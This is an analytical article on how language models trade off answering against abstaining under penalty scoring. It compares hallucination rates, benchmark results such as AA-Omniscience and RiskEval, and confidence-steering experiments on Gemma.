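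The grading rules also affect what counts as abstaining. One example given to the grading model uses the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply starts with a disclaimer of knowledge and then lists two people who might have proposed it, one of whom is the right answer. The correct grade for this reply is "not attempted". A model can therefore include its best guess without risking a point, as long as the disclaimer comes first.

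### Results from 2025

Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 points. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. As on SimpleQA, a negative score means that a model answered at least some questions on which it had less than an even chance of being right. It may have been overconfident or assumed that the penalty for errors was smaller than it was.

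Two of the models show why the hallucination rate needs care. The paper gives accuracy and the hallucination rate, and the other columns follow from them:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined or partially right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 44% |

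Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, mainly because Haiku declined so many questions. When it did answer, its answers were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku the more reliable kind of model and suggest that it may suit systems that can pass declined questions to a search tool. This makes sense for users who have such a tool, but users who see only the answers would find the two models about equally trustworthy.

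Haiku probably wasn't declining questions at random. If it had been, it would have got about 42% of the questions right had it answered them all. That would mean it knew about as much as GPT-5, a much more capable model. Some of its abstentions were probably on questions it was less likely to get right, though the published figures can't show how many.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead in a different way, by answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a score of 13 points and an accuracy 14 percentage points above that of Grok 4, which had been joint first with 39%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was therefore about 53%, and about 40% of its replies were wrong. Abstentions and partially correct answers made up only the remaining 7% or so, which means the model still answered nearly every question.

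### The current version

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

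The best scores have nevertheless risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, and Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 11%.

These figures are enough to work out the rest. For Fable, an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 mean that 22% of replies were wrong. For Carbon, if x is the percentage right, the percentage wrong is 0.11 × (100 − x). The net score gives x − 0.11 × (100 − x) = 54, so x is about 59. The results are approximate, since the published figures are rounded:

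| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partially right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 93% | 76% |
| Score at λ = 0 | 59 | 68 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at λ = 3 | 45 | 2 |

Carbon's low rate is good evidence that it abstained selectively. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% right by answering everything, but no model has got more than 68% right on this benchmark. Carbon must therefore have been much more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. It may also have withheld some right answers, each of which would have earned a point, but the number is unknown.

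Fable scores higher than Carbon when the penalty is below about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%, and Carbon scores higher when the penalty is above that. Kalai and colleagues expected this trade-off when examiners don't announce a confidence target. Fable's 22 wrong answers per 100 questions may come from poor judgement of its own knowledge, or from using a lower threshold than is optimal under the scoring rule. If Artificial Analysis told both models that they would lose 3 points for each error, Fable might decline many more questions and close the gap.

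The models with the lowest hallucination rates decline often. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but isn't among the top three for net score, so its accuracy can be at most about 49%. It must have declined or only partially answered about half of the questions. On the original version, Artificial Analysis at one point listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards. Kalai and colleagues note in their post that a small model can more easily know its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must determine how confident to be in its answer.

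Learning more answers can raise or lower the rate. A model that gets 40 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 40/60, or 67%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had been getting wrong, the rate falls to 10/30, or 33%. If it instead learns the answers to the 20 it had been declining, the rate rises to 40/40, or 100%, even though it makes no more mistakes than before.

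The hallucination rate counts towards Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, and doesn't use the net score. A model with 70% right, 25% wrong and 5% declined gets 7 points for accuracy and 0.83 for non-hallucination, or 7.83 of the 15 available. If it then learns the answers to a fifth of the questions it had declined, it gets 7.10 and 0.69, or 7.79. Learning those answers therefore lowers its index score slightly, though it would raise its net score by one point.

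Some benchmarks penalise false statements without giving models any reason to abstain. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a model produces documents for a legal task, and a material hallucination cancels all the credit for that task. But an empty submission would earn no credit either, so declining can't improve a model's score, however unsure the model is. The results are evidence of how often models make things up, but they can't show how confident a model must be before it will answer.

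### Limits of the benchmark evidence

AA-Omniscience uses a single penalty, and the models weren't told what it was. Even if they had been, each choice to answer or abstain would show at most whether the model's confidence was above or below 50%. Rescoring the results at other penalties, as in the tables above, helps someone choosing between models, but it doesn't change which questions the models answered.

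Artificial Analysis also asks each question only once. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the overall scores barely changed, so one run is enough for a stable total. But a model may still have made different choices on the same question in different runs.

AA-Omniscience doesn't collect stated confidence, so its results can't show whether models' decisions to abstain match the confidence they report. Artificial Analysis does collect it for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, where models attach a confidence between 0% and 100% to each answer. But the HLE-Diamond score counts only right answers, so models gain nothing by abstaining. The company therefore has decisions to answer or abstain on one set of questions and stated confidence on another. It could compare the two directly by also asking models for their confidence on the AA-Omniscience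 questions, in a separate conversation.

Developers may also have tuned their models to the score. AA-Omniscience has been part of the Intelligence Index since January 2026, and its prompt and scoring formula are public. Removing the published questions protects against memorised answers. At the launch of version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the new public questions and the private ones differed by only 0.2 points on average, so a larger gap later would suggest that models had seen the public set in training. This comparison wouldn't detect a model that had learned to say "I don't know" more readily in response to this style of prompt, because the model would do so on both sets.

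Tuning of that kind could raise a negative score towards zero, but it can't explain a score of 54, since abstaining at random lowers a positive score on average. If Google did train Carbon for this benchmark, the training improved its choice of which questions to decline, its knowledge, or both. AA-Omniscience scores can't show whether that improvement would carry over to a different prompt or a penalty of 9.

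## Experiments that state the penalty in the prompt

To test whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors rises, an examiner has to tell the model the penalty and vary it. Wang and colleagues did this with ten models in a test called RiskEval. The models included GPT-5-mini, the smaller GPT-5-nano, Gemini-3-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of which reasons at length before it replies. The questions came from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), which is extremely hard; GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that most of these models nearly always get right.

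Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and the reply "ABSTAIN" scored 0. The prompt then asked for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence. Only λ changed between runs, from 0 up to 100. The prompt never gave the break-even threshold, so a model had to work out that, at a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. The researchers used 128 questions at each penalty on HLE and GSM8K, too few to detect a small change in abstention but enough to detect the near-total abstention that a penalty of 100 should produce on HLE.

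### Policy consistency and normalised regret

RiskEval compares what a model does with what it should do if its stated confidence is correct. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the two agree. Suppose the penalty is 10, so that the threshold is 10/11, or 90.9%, and a model answers all five of these questions:

| Stated confidence | Best choice at that confidence | Consistent? | Normalised regret |
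|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Answer | Yes | 0 |
| 92% | Answer | Yes | 0 |
| 88% | Abstain | No | 0.029 |
| 85% | Abstain | No | 0.059 |
| 60% | Abstain | No | 0.309 |

The model's policy consistency is 2/5, or 0.40. Normalised regret is 0 when the choice is consistent and the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when it is inconsistent. It averages 0.079 here. Multiplying by 1 + λ, or 11, gives the model's expected loss by its own estimate, 0.87 points per question.

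A model can do very badly on consistency but well on regret. If it had stated 90% confidence for all five questions and answered them, its consistency would be 0, but its average regret would be 0.009. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are right, so a model that states 99% confidence and loses 50 points by getting all five wrong still has perfect consistency and no regret.

A third measure, normalised utility, does depend on the marks. It is the average score divided by 1 + λ, which is equivalent to using the version of the scoring rule with smaller numbers. Abstaining on every question therefore still scores 0.

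### What changed as the penalty rose

The models kept answering nearly all the questions, even when the penalty was high enough that, given their stated confidence, they should have declined most of them. Their average stated confidence also stayed about the same. The paper's abstract presents this steady confidence as a second failure, but its appendix calls it desirable. The appendix's view is more convincing, because the penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right and so should have changed only the models' decisions about whether to answer.

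Policy consistency was high up to a penalty of 5 and fell sharply from 10 onwards. Wang and colleagues describe this as a transition into unstable behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the models kept answering as before while the threshold rose above the confidence they usually state. The threshold is 83% at a penalty of 5 and 91% at a penalty of 10, and five of the ten models had an average stated confidence on HLE between these values.

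These are the results for four of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Normalised utility, own choices | Normalised utility, break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
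| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Gemini-3-Flash made inconsistent choices on about 60% of questions, but its average stated confidence of 0.888 was close to the 0.909 needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10. Dividing its regret by its share of inconsistent choices gives an average miss of 14 percentage points. The same calculation gives 46 points for GPT-5-nano and 7 for GPT-4.1-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini was the least consistent of the four models.

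GPT-4.1-mini had the worst actual score in the table despite its small regret. It stated 91% confidence on average, with an expected calibration error of 0.84. Answering would have been a minor mistake if its stated confidence had been accurate, but nearly all its answers were wrong.

### Applying the break-even rule outside the model

The last column of the table shows the results when Wang and colleagues decided for the model whether to answer. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence passed a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). This raised the score of all ten models on HLE.

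A model can lose points by not acting on its stated confidence or by stating its confidence inaccurately, and comparing its scores before and after the rule shows how much it lost each way. Gemini-3-Flash gained about 0.35 from the rule, which is what it had lost by not acting on its stated confidence. Its score was still 0.17 below zero because its stated confidence was inaccurate. If answers stated at 95% confidence were right 95% of the time, every answer the rule allowed would have an expected score of at least zero, and the total could be negative only by bad luck. GPT-5-nano gained 0.68 and ended 0.004 below zero, so almost all of its loss came from not acting on its stated confidence.

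That result exaggerates how much useful information GPT-5-nano had and ignored. Its stated confidence averaged 51%, so hardly any of its answers could pass a threshold of 91% or more, and the rule declined nearly everything. All ten models scored below zero on HLE even with the rule, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The gains on HLE are strong evidence that the models answered too many questions, but much weaker evidence that their stated confidence can identify which answers are worth giving.

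A better way to test whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to track its accuracy as its answers are discarded, starting with the least confident. Wang and colleagues average the accuracy over all stages of this process, and the result should be close to the model's ordinary accuracy if its confidence is uninformative. For Gemini-3-Flash on HLE, the average was 0.53. The model's score and calibration error imply an ordinary accuracy between about 0.39 and 0.47, so its stated confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, the rule raised three models' scores to just above zero at the high penalties, including that of Gemini-3-Flash, which went from −0.063 to 0.007.

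Enforcing the rule can also lower utility. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81% at the high penalties, while its accuracy was probably around 96%. Enforcing the rule made it withhold correct answers, and its normalised utility fell from 0.005 to 0.002. Its policy consistency was 0.021, so its own decisions had almost never followed its stated confidence, and it had done slightly better as a result. That better result came from answering nearly everything, which works when the questions are easy, rather than from good judgement. The model also answered nearly everything on GPQA Diamond, where its policy consistency was even lower, at 0.005, and its normalised utility was −0.274.

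Applying the rule therefore requires a better confidence signal than the one most models state. Moon tried this with 12 versions of small open models, using P(True) after recalibrating it on questions with known answers. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the models' coverage under the rule was 46%, 17% and 4%. Their average normalised utility was 0.092, 0.012 and 0.001, all above the zero they would get by abstaining on every question.

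Those results depended on having marked questions from the same sets. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and then applied the rule to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, coverage was 29% and the score fell below zero. The score at 75% was also below zero with P(True) that had not been recalibrated. Enforcing the rule makes decisions follow the confidence signal, but it can't correct a signal that is too high for the questions being asked.

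### Separate prompts for answering, confidence and arithmetic

RiskEval's main finding had a precedent. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. They stated the payoffs as pairs, with the points for a right answer first:

| Payoffs | Equivalent penalty λ | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −8 | 8 | 89% |
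| 1, −4 | 4 | 80% |
| 4, −1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 8, −1 | 0.125 | 11% |

All the questions had four options, so even a blind guess was worth making under the last two pairs. The researchers compared a prompt that stated the payoffs and offered the option to refuse with one that did neither. At a penalty of 8, the first prompt raised the six-model average score only from −3.66 to −3.47 on GPQA and from −0.62 to −0.57 on MedQA. Using separate calls to answer, estimate confidence and decide whether to refuse greatly improved the GPQA score and also raised the MedQA average to −0.16.

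Two reasoning models needed the separate calls as well. On GPQA at a penalty of 8, o3-mini scored −1.69 without being told the payoffs and −1.74 when told, but −0.52 with separate calls. DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.68 to −1.41 and then to −0.23. (One result looks like an error. At a penalty of 4, a single prompt listing the three steps gave these models −2.74 and −2.72, almost exactly the −2.75 that blind guessing would earn. A fault in reading the replies seems more likely than a collapse in both models' judgement.)

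Their explanation is that models can handle a pure gamble but fail to combine that skill with answering a question. They also had GPT-4o-mini check the replies for explicit expected-value calculations. These were far more common with separate calls, while listing the steps in one prompt did little to increase them. Larger models were not consistently more likely to do the calculation when everything was in one prompt.

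RiskEval offers a test of this explanation. In a second version of the prompt, Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" to avoid the penalty if they weren't confident enough. Abstention, regret and consistency hardly changed. Wu and colleagues' explanation predicts this result, even though the new instruction tells the model how to combine two of the skills, because their own single prompt with the steps spelled out had failed in much the same way. The result does rule out the possibility that the models simply hadn't realised their confidence was relevant.

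A habit of answering explains the result equally well. RiskEval instructs the model to "provide your best answer", and the model then uses a single reply both to work out an answer and to decide whether to give it.

To tell the explanations apart, Moon showed small models their own answer, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it under a stated threshold. The models didn't have to estimate their confidence and had almost nothing to calculate, but their choices hardly responded to the threshold. They responded more when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, so seeing an answer seems to be much of the problem for these models. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, fit Wu and colleagues' account better. They made some use of a probability when Moon supplied it, but abstained only about 3 percentage points more on their own answers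 as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after allowing for a confidence measure based on the models' output probabilities. RiskEval mainly tests whether a model's confidence cut-off for answering changes with the penalty. A model can use much the same cut-off at every penalty and still be more likely to decline the questions it is least confident about.

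### Paying models to abstain

Neither RiskEval nor Wu and colleagues gave points for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn points for saying "I don't know". In their main set-up, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when p is above 70%. With a penalty of β and an abstention reward of γ, this threshold is (β + γ)/(1 + β).

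The prompt also asked for a stated confidence, and for a best guess whenever the model abstained. The researchers could therefore mark an answer to every question. For GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions of PopQA, coverage was as follows:

| Wrong answer | Abstention | Break-even threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reward | 0% | 88% |
| −1 | No reward | 50% | 85% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
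| −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| −1 | 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 65% |
| −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| −1 | 40 | Over 100% | About 43% |

(The last figure follows from the error rates in the paper. The paper also gives a coverage of 56% for the 70% row in one place, but its error rates there match the 69% it gives elsewhere. A further uncertainty is that the appendix lists the identifier of GPT-5.5 next to the name GPT-5 mini.)

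Introducing a reward of 0.2 points for abstaining cut coverage by 16 percentage points, although it raised the confidence threshold for answering by only 10. Raising the threshold by another 30 points cut coverage by just 4 more. A hundredfold increase in the penalty had no visible effect, even though the model should have answered only when nearly certain. In the last row, an abstention is worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should never have answered, but it still answered more than two-fifths of the questions.

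Even the 4-point drop may not be a response to the threshold. Zong and colleagues multiplied all three payoffs in the 70% row by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the best choice. Coverage still varied by about as much, between 64% and 69%.

Text with no bearing on the score had more influence. The researchers added five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the payoffs of the 70% row, coverage fell from 69% to 56%. The extra abstentions were reasonably well chosen, and clearly better than blanket hedging. The share of would-be wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld rose from 48% to 64%, while the share of would-be right answers it withheld rose from 10% to 19%. But the model was still right on only 64.5% of the questions it answered, below the 70% the payoffs required. It earned an average of 0.34 points per question,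 less than the 0.40 it would have earned by saying "I don't know" every time.

Zong and colleagues also compared their full prompt with a simpler method, in which they asked for stated confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles and kept the most confident answers until coverage matched. Their measure was the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld:

| Model | Full prompt | Ranking by stated confidence |
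|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The full prompt's reported average improvement is 28.7%, but most of it comes from Llama, an old and small model. For GPT-5 mini, having an outside method select the answers worked better than letting the model choose.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number also affected whether it answered. When Zong and colleagues removed this request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage dropped from 56% to 25%, and its abstentions became less selective. A model that has to give its confidence and its decision in one reply, as in RiskEval, may therefore decide differently than it would if asked only for an answer.

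### The wording of the option to abstain

Moon measured how much a model's abstention depends on the way the prompt offers it. At a threshold of 75%, the 12 small models abstained 20% of the time on average. An extra line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Stating the rule as point penalties instead of a threshold gave 24%, and simply permitting abstention, with no threshold, gave 55%. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point.

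The 91% alone doesn't show that the scoring rule strongly influenced these models. But wording can't fully explain RiskEval's low abstention rates, because its second prompt named the reply "ABSTAIN" and told the models when to use it. Moon's models were also much smaller than most of those in RiskEval, and may follow a format instruction more literally.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar contrast on questions with no correct option. They took 1,118 maths questions with ten options each and deleted the correct one. Choosing any of the remaining nine lost a point, while abstaining scored 0. To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve anyway, they looked at those it had answered correctly in every run before the deletion. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19%, even though the prompt included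 an instruction to abstain if no option was valid.

For six other models, Kim and Jung varied the penalty and the instruction separately. The figures are the percentage of previously solved questions on which the model chose a wrong option:

| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5, with warning | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| Penalty of 1, with warning | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| Penalty of 2, with warning | 13.2 | 9.9 |
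| Penalty of 1, no further instruction | 23.5 | 31.2 |
| Penalty of 1, told to consider uncertainty | 21.5 | 32.5 |

The warning, an instruction to abstain if none of the options is valid, cut the error rate by almost half for GPT-5-mini and by more than two-thirds for Gemini 3.0 Flash. A general reminder about uncertainty did little, much like RiskEval's instruction to use confidence. Giving the model a specific reason to doubt the options worked better than telling it to act on any doubt it already had.

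The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence here than in RiskEval. A right answer was nominally worth 4 points, so the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model would answer under all three if it wrongly thought an option had an even chance of being right, and abstain under all three if it recognised that every option was wrong.

Kim and Jung tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at a single penalty, so their results can't show whether those models respond to the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, is the newest model that any of these studies tested with varied payoffs. Larger models may respond more to such changes. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the stated confidence threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would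 have by abstaining on every question.

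## Experiments that state a confidence threshold and examine the model's internal signals

An examiner can tell the model how confident it must be before it answers, instead of stating a penalty from which the model has to work out that threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, does this in the last of its four phases. In the first three, Kumaran and colleagues measure each model's confidence, give it the option to abstain, and alter one model's internal signals to see whether it abstains more or less.

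The experiments tested GPT-4o, a version of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next-80B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. No answer earned or lost points in any phase, so the results show how models follow instructions about caution, not how they respond to incentives.

### Confidence before abstention is possible

SimpleQA questions normally require a written answer. Kumaran and colleagues made 1,000 of them multiple-choice by having a small model write three wrong options for each. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The models being tested had to reply with a single digit and could not decline. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

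Log-probability confidence here is the probability of the chosen digit. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They used another 1,000 questions to find the constant that brought confidence closest to accuracy, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. If the model gives one option 99.7% and the other three 0.1% each, dividing the scores by 4.1 lowers the top probability to 64%. DeepSeek was so overconfident that it needed a constant of 29.3.

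Each model stated its confidence in response to a separate prompt containing the question and the model's own answer. It chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities beside it.

Kumaran and colleagues took both confidence readings before mentioning abstention to the models. When they instead measured GPT-4o's confidence after stating a threshold, it strongly predicted abstention, with a correlation of −0.91. But the threshold had already changed the probabilities of the options, so using them to explain the decision to abstain would have been circular.

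### Free abstention

The models then saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. The warning was misleading because every question had a correct option.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy on declined questions | Implied threshold |
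|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% | 38% |

(Both accuracies in the middle columns follow from the paper's rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The paper itself prints slightly higher accuracies on answered questions for Qwen and Gemma, 73% and 60.5%. The estimate for declined questions assumes that a model would have kept its earlier answers. This is only roughly true, since GPT-4o's preferred option changed on 18% of questions.)

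All four models were only slightly more accurate on the questions they answered than on those they declined. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and it would probably have got about 60% of them right. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it would have scored 16.6 points per 100 questions, compared with 27.4 if it had answered everything. With a penalty of 3, abstaining would have raised its score from −45 to −10. That is better than the roughly −20 it would have scored by abstaining at random at the same rate, but worse than the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

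The implied thresholds come from the fitted curves described in the first section. The reported threshold for GPT-4o is about 77%, but this figure calls for some caution because the coefficients of a simpler curve in the supplement, based on confidence alone, imply a halfway point of about 56%.

The change from answering to abstaining is also gradual. A 10-point rise in confidence near the threshold lowers GPT-4o's chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

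Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other possible causes of abstention: how hard the question was, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and what the question was about. When all four were fitted together, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. But it left most of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect.

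The wording of the prompt greatly affected the abstention rate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave GPT-4o its own answers to similar questions and asked whether to show them to a user or abstain. It abstained on 72.2% of questions with a similar warning and 34.6% without it. An implied threshold therefore describes a model's behaviour under a particular prompt, and the 77% may partly reflect GPT-4o's belief that some questions had no right option.

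Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. So few abstentions make it hard to fit a reliable curve. Leaving Llama out weakens their suggestion that different models converge on using confidence to decide when to abstain, because the finding covers only the four models that abstained often enough to study, and Llama may have been an exception.

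### Steering Gemma's confidence

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because some other feature of the questions affects both. To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's internal state directly.

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use. Kumaran and colleagues chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma strongly preferred one of the real options to abstaining, and on the other 25 it preferred one only slightly. They subtracted the average activations for the weak preferences from those for the strong ones, and the result is called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one layer moves the model towards its state on the strong-preference questions, and subtracting it does the reverse. The change was small, at most 6% of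 the size of the activations.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Both of these figures are averages over 11 layers around the middle of the network.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answer options, and another 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

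The 67% is less informative than it seems. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had a higher probability than any real option. The analysis used the change in the gap between these same probabilities as its intermediate step. A push that widened the gap in favour of the real options was bound to reduce abstention, whatever caused the change.

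The steering vector has a similar weakness. Kumaran and colleagues picked the 50 questions by the size of that gap with the abstention option available, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5 as well as doubt about the answer.

Steering had only a small effect on accuracy. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when low-confidence steering cut coverage to 33.5%, and 53.7% right when high-confidence steering raised it to 93%. The additional answers must have been right about half the time. The vector changed something that strongly affected abstention but was only weakly related to whether answers were right.

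### Instructed thresholds from 0 to 100%

In the final phase, the prompt told each model to estimate its chance of being right without writing the number down. The model was supposed to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and to reply "5" to request advice from an oracle model if it was below. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

A model that followed this instruction would answer at 80% confidence whenever the threshold was below 80% and abstain whenever it was above. To describe what the models did instead, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the probability of abstaining from the stated threshold, the confidence measured in the first phase and the difficulty of the question. The curve gives the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For GPT-4o, leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it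 is

indifference threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

The first number is the scale, which measures how much the model's confidence counts relative to the stated threshold. The second is the shift, a general tendency to answer or abstain. Perfect obedience would mean a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's rule gives 144 − 97.6, or about 46%:

| Confidence | Indifference threshold if obedient | GPT-4o's indifference threshold |
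|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o therefore abstained far more than the instruction required. Below about 54% confidence, its indifference threshold is negative, so the rule predicts that it would usually abstain even if told to answer at any confidence above 0%. The rule also predicts that, at a stated threshold of 90%, it would usually abstain even if certain. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models given a penalty abstained far too little. The next section covers experiments that present the same decision both with a stated threshold and with a penalty.

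Under the rule, the probability of abstaining rises gradually with the threshold. At 80% confidence, the fitted probability is about 18% when the threshold is 0, 53% when it is 50%, 75% when it is 80% and 85% when it is 100%. If the model followed the threshold exactly, the probability would jump from 0 to 100% as the threshold passed 80%.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the threshold. The instruction made it abstain more, but many of the extra abstentions must have been on questions it would have got right.

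Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. The simple risk aversion described earlier, where a model counts each lost point as k points, doesn't fit the rule well because k would have to change with the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4o is indifferent between answering and abstaining when its confidence is 82%, which implies a k of about 4.6. At a threshold of 10%, it is indifferent at 60%, which implies a k of about 13. The prompt may also have encouraged abstention by offering free, perfect advice from an oracle, which gives a model a reason to abstain even when it is fairly confident.

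The scale and the shift are also hard to interpret, because the rule uses a confidence figure that the researchers calculated from GPT-4o's probabilities, whereas the prompt told the model to use its own rating. If that rating was lower than the calculated figure, GPT-4o could have followed the instruction and still produced this rule.

### Differences between the four models

The other models had very different rules. The paper's examples at 80% confidence leave out the adjustment for question difficulty, which is large for two of the models. The last column adds it back for a question of average difficulty, using the coefficients in the supplement:

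| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence | With the difficulty adjustment, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 62% |

Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated, since its scale is close to 1 and its shift is small. With the adjustment, it looks too willing to answer. When told to require 95% confidence, it would still answer an average question slightly more than half the time at 80% confidence. Yet the same model abstained on 82% of questions when the prompt warned it to be careful, so its willingness to answer can't be a fixed property of the model.

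Gemma's low scale suggests that its confidence had too little effect on whether it abstained. Noisy measurement may explain part of this, because a curve fitted to a noisy measure of confidence underestimates that effect. Gemma's log-probability confidence was the worst of the four at separating right answers from wrong ones.

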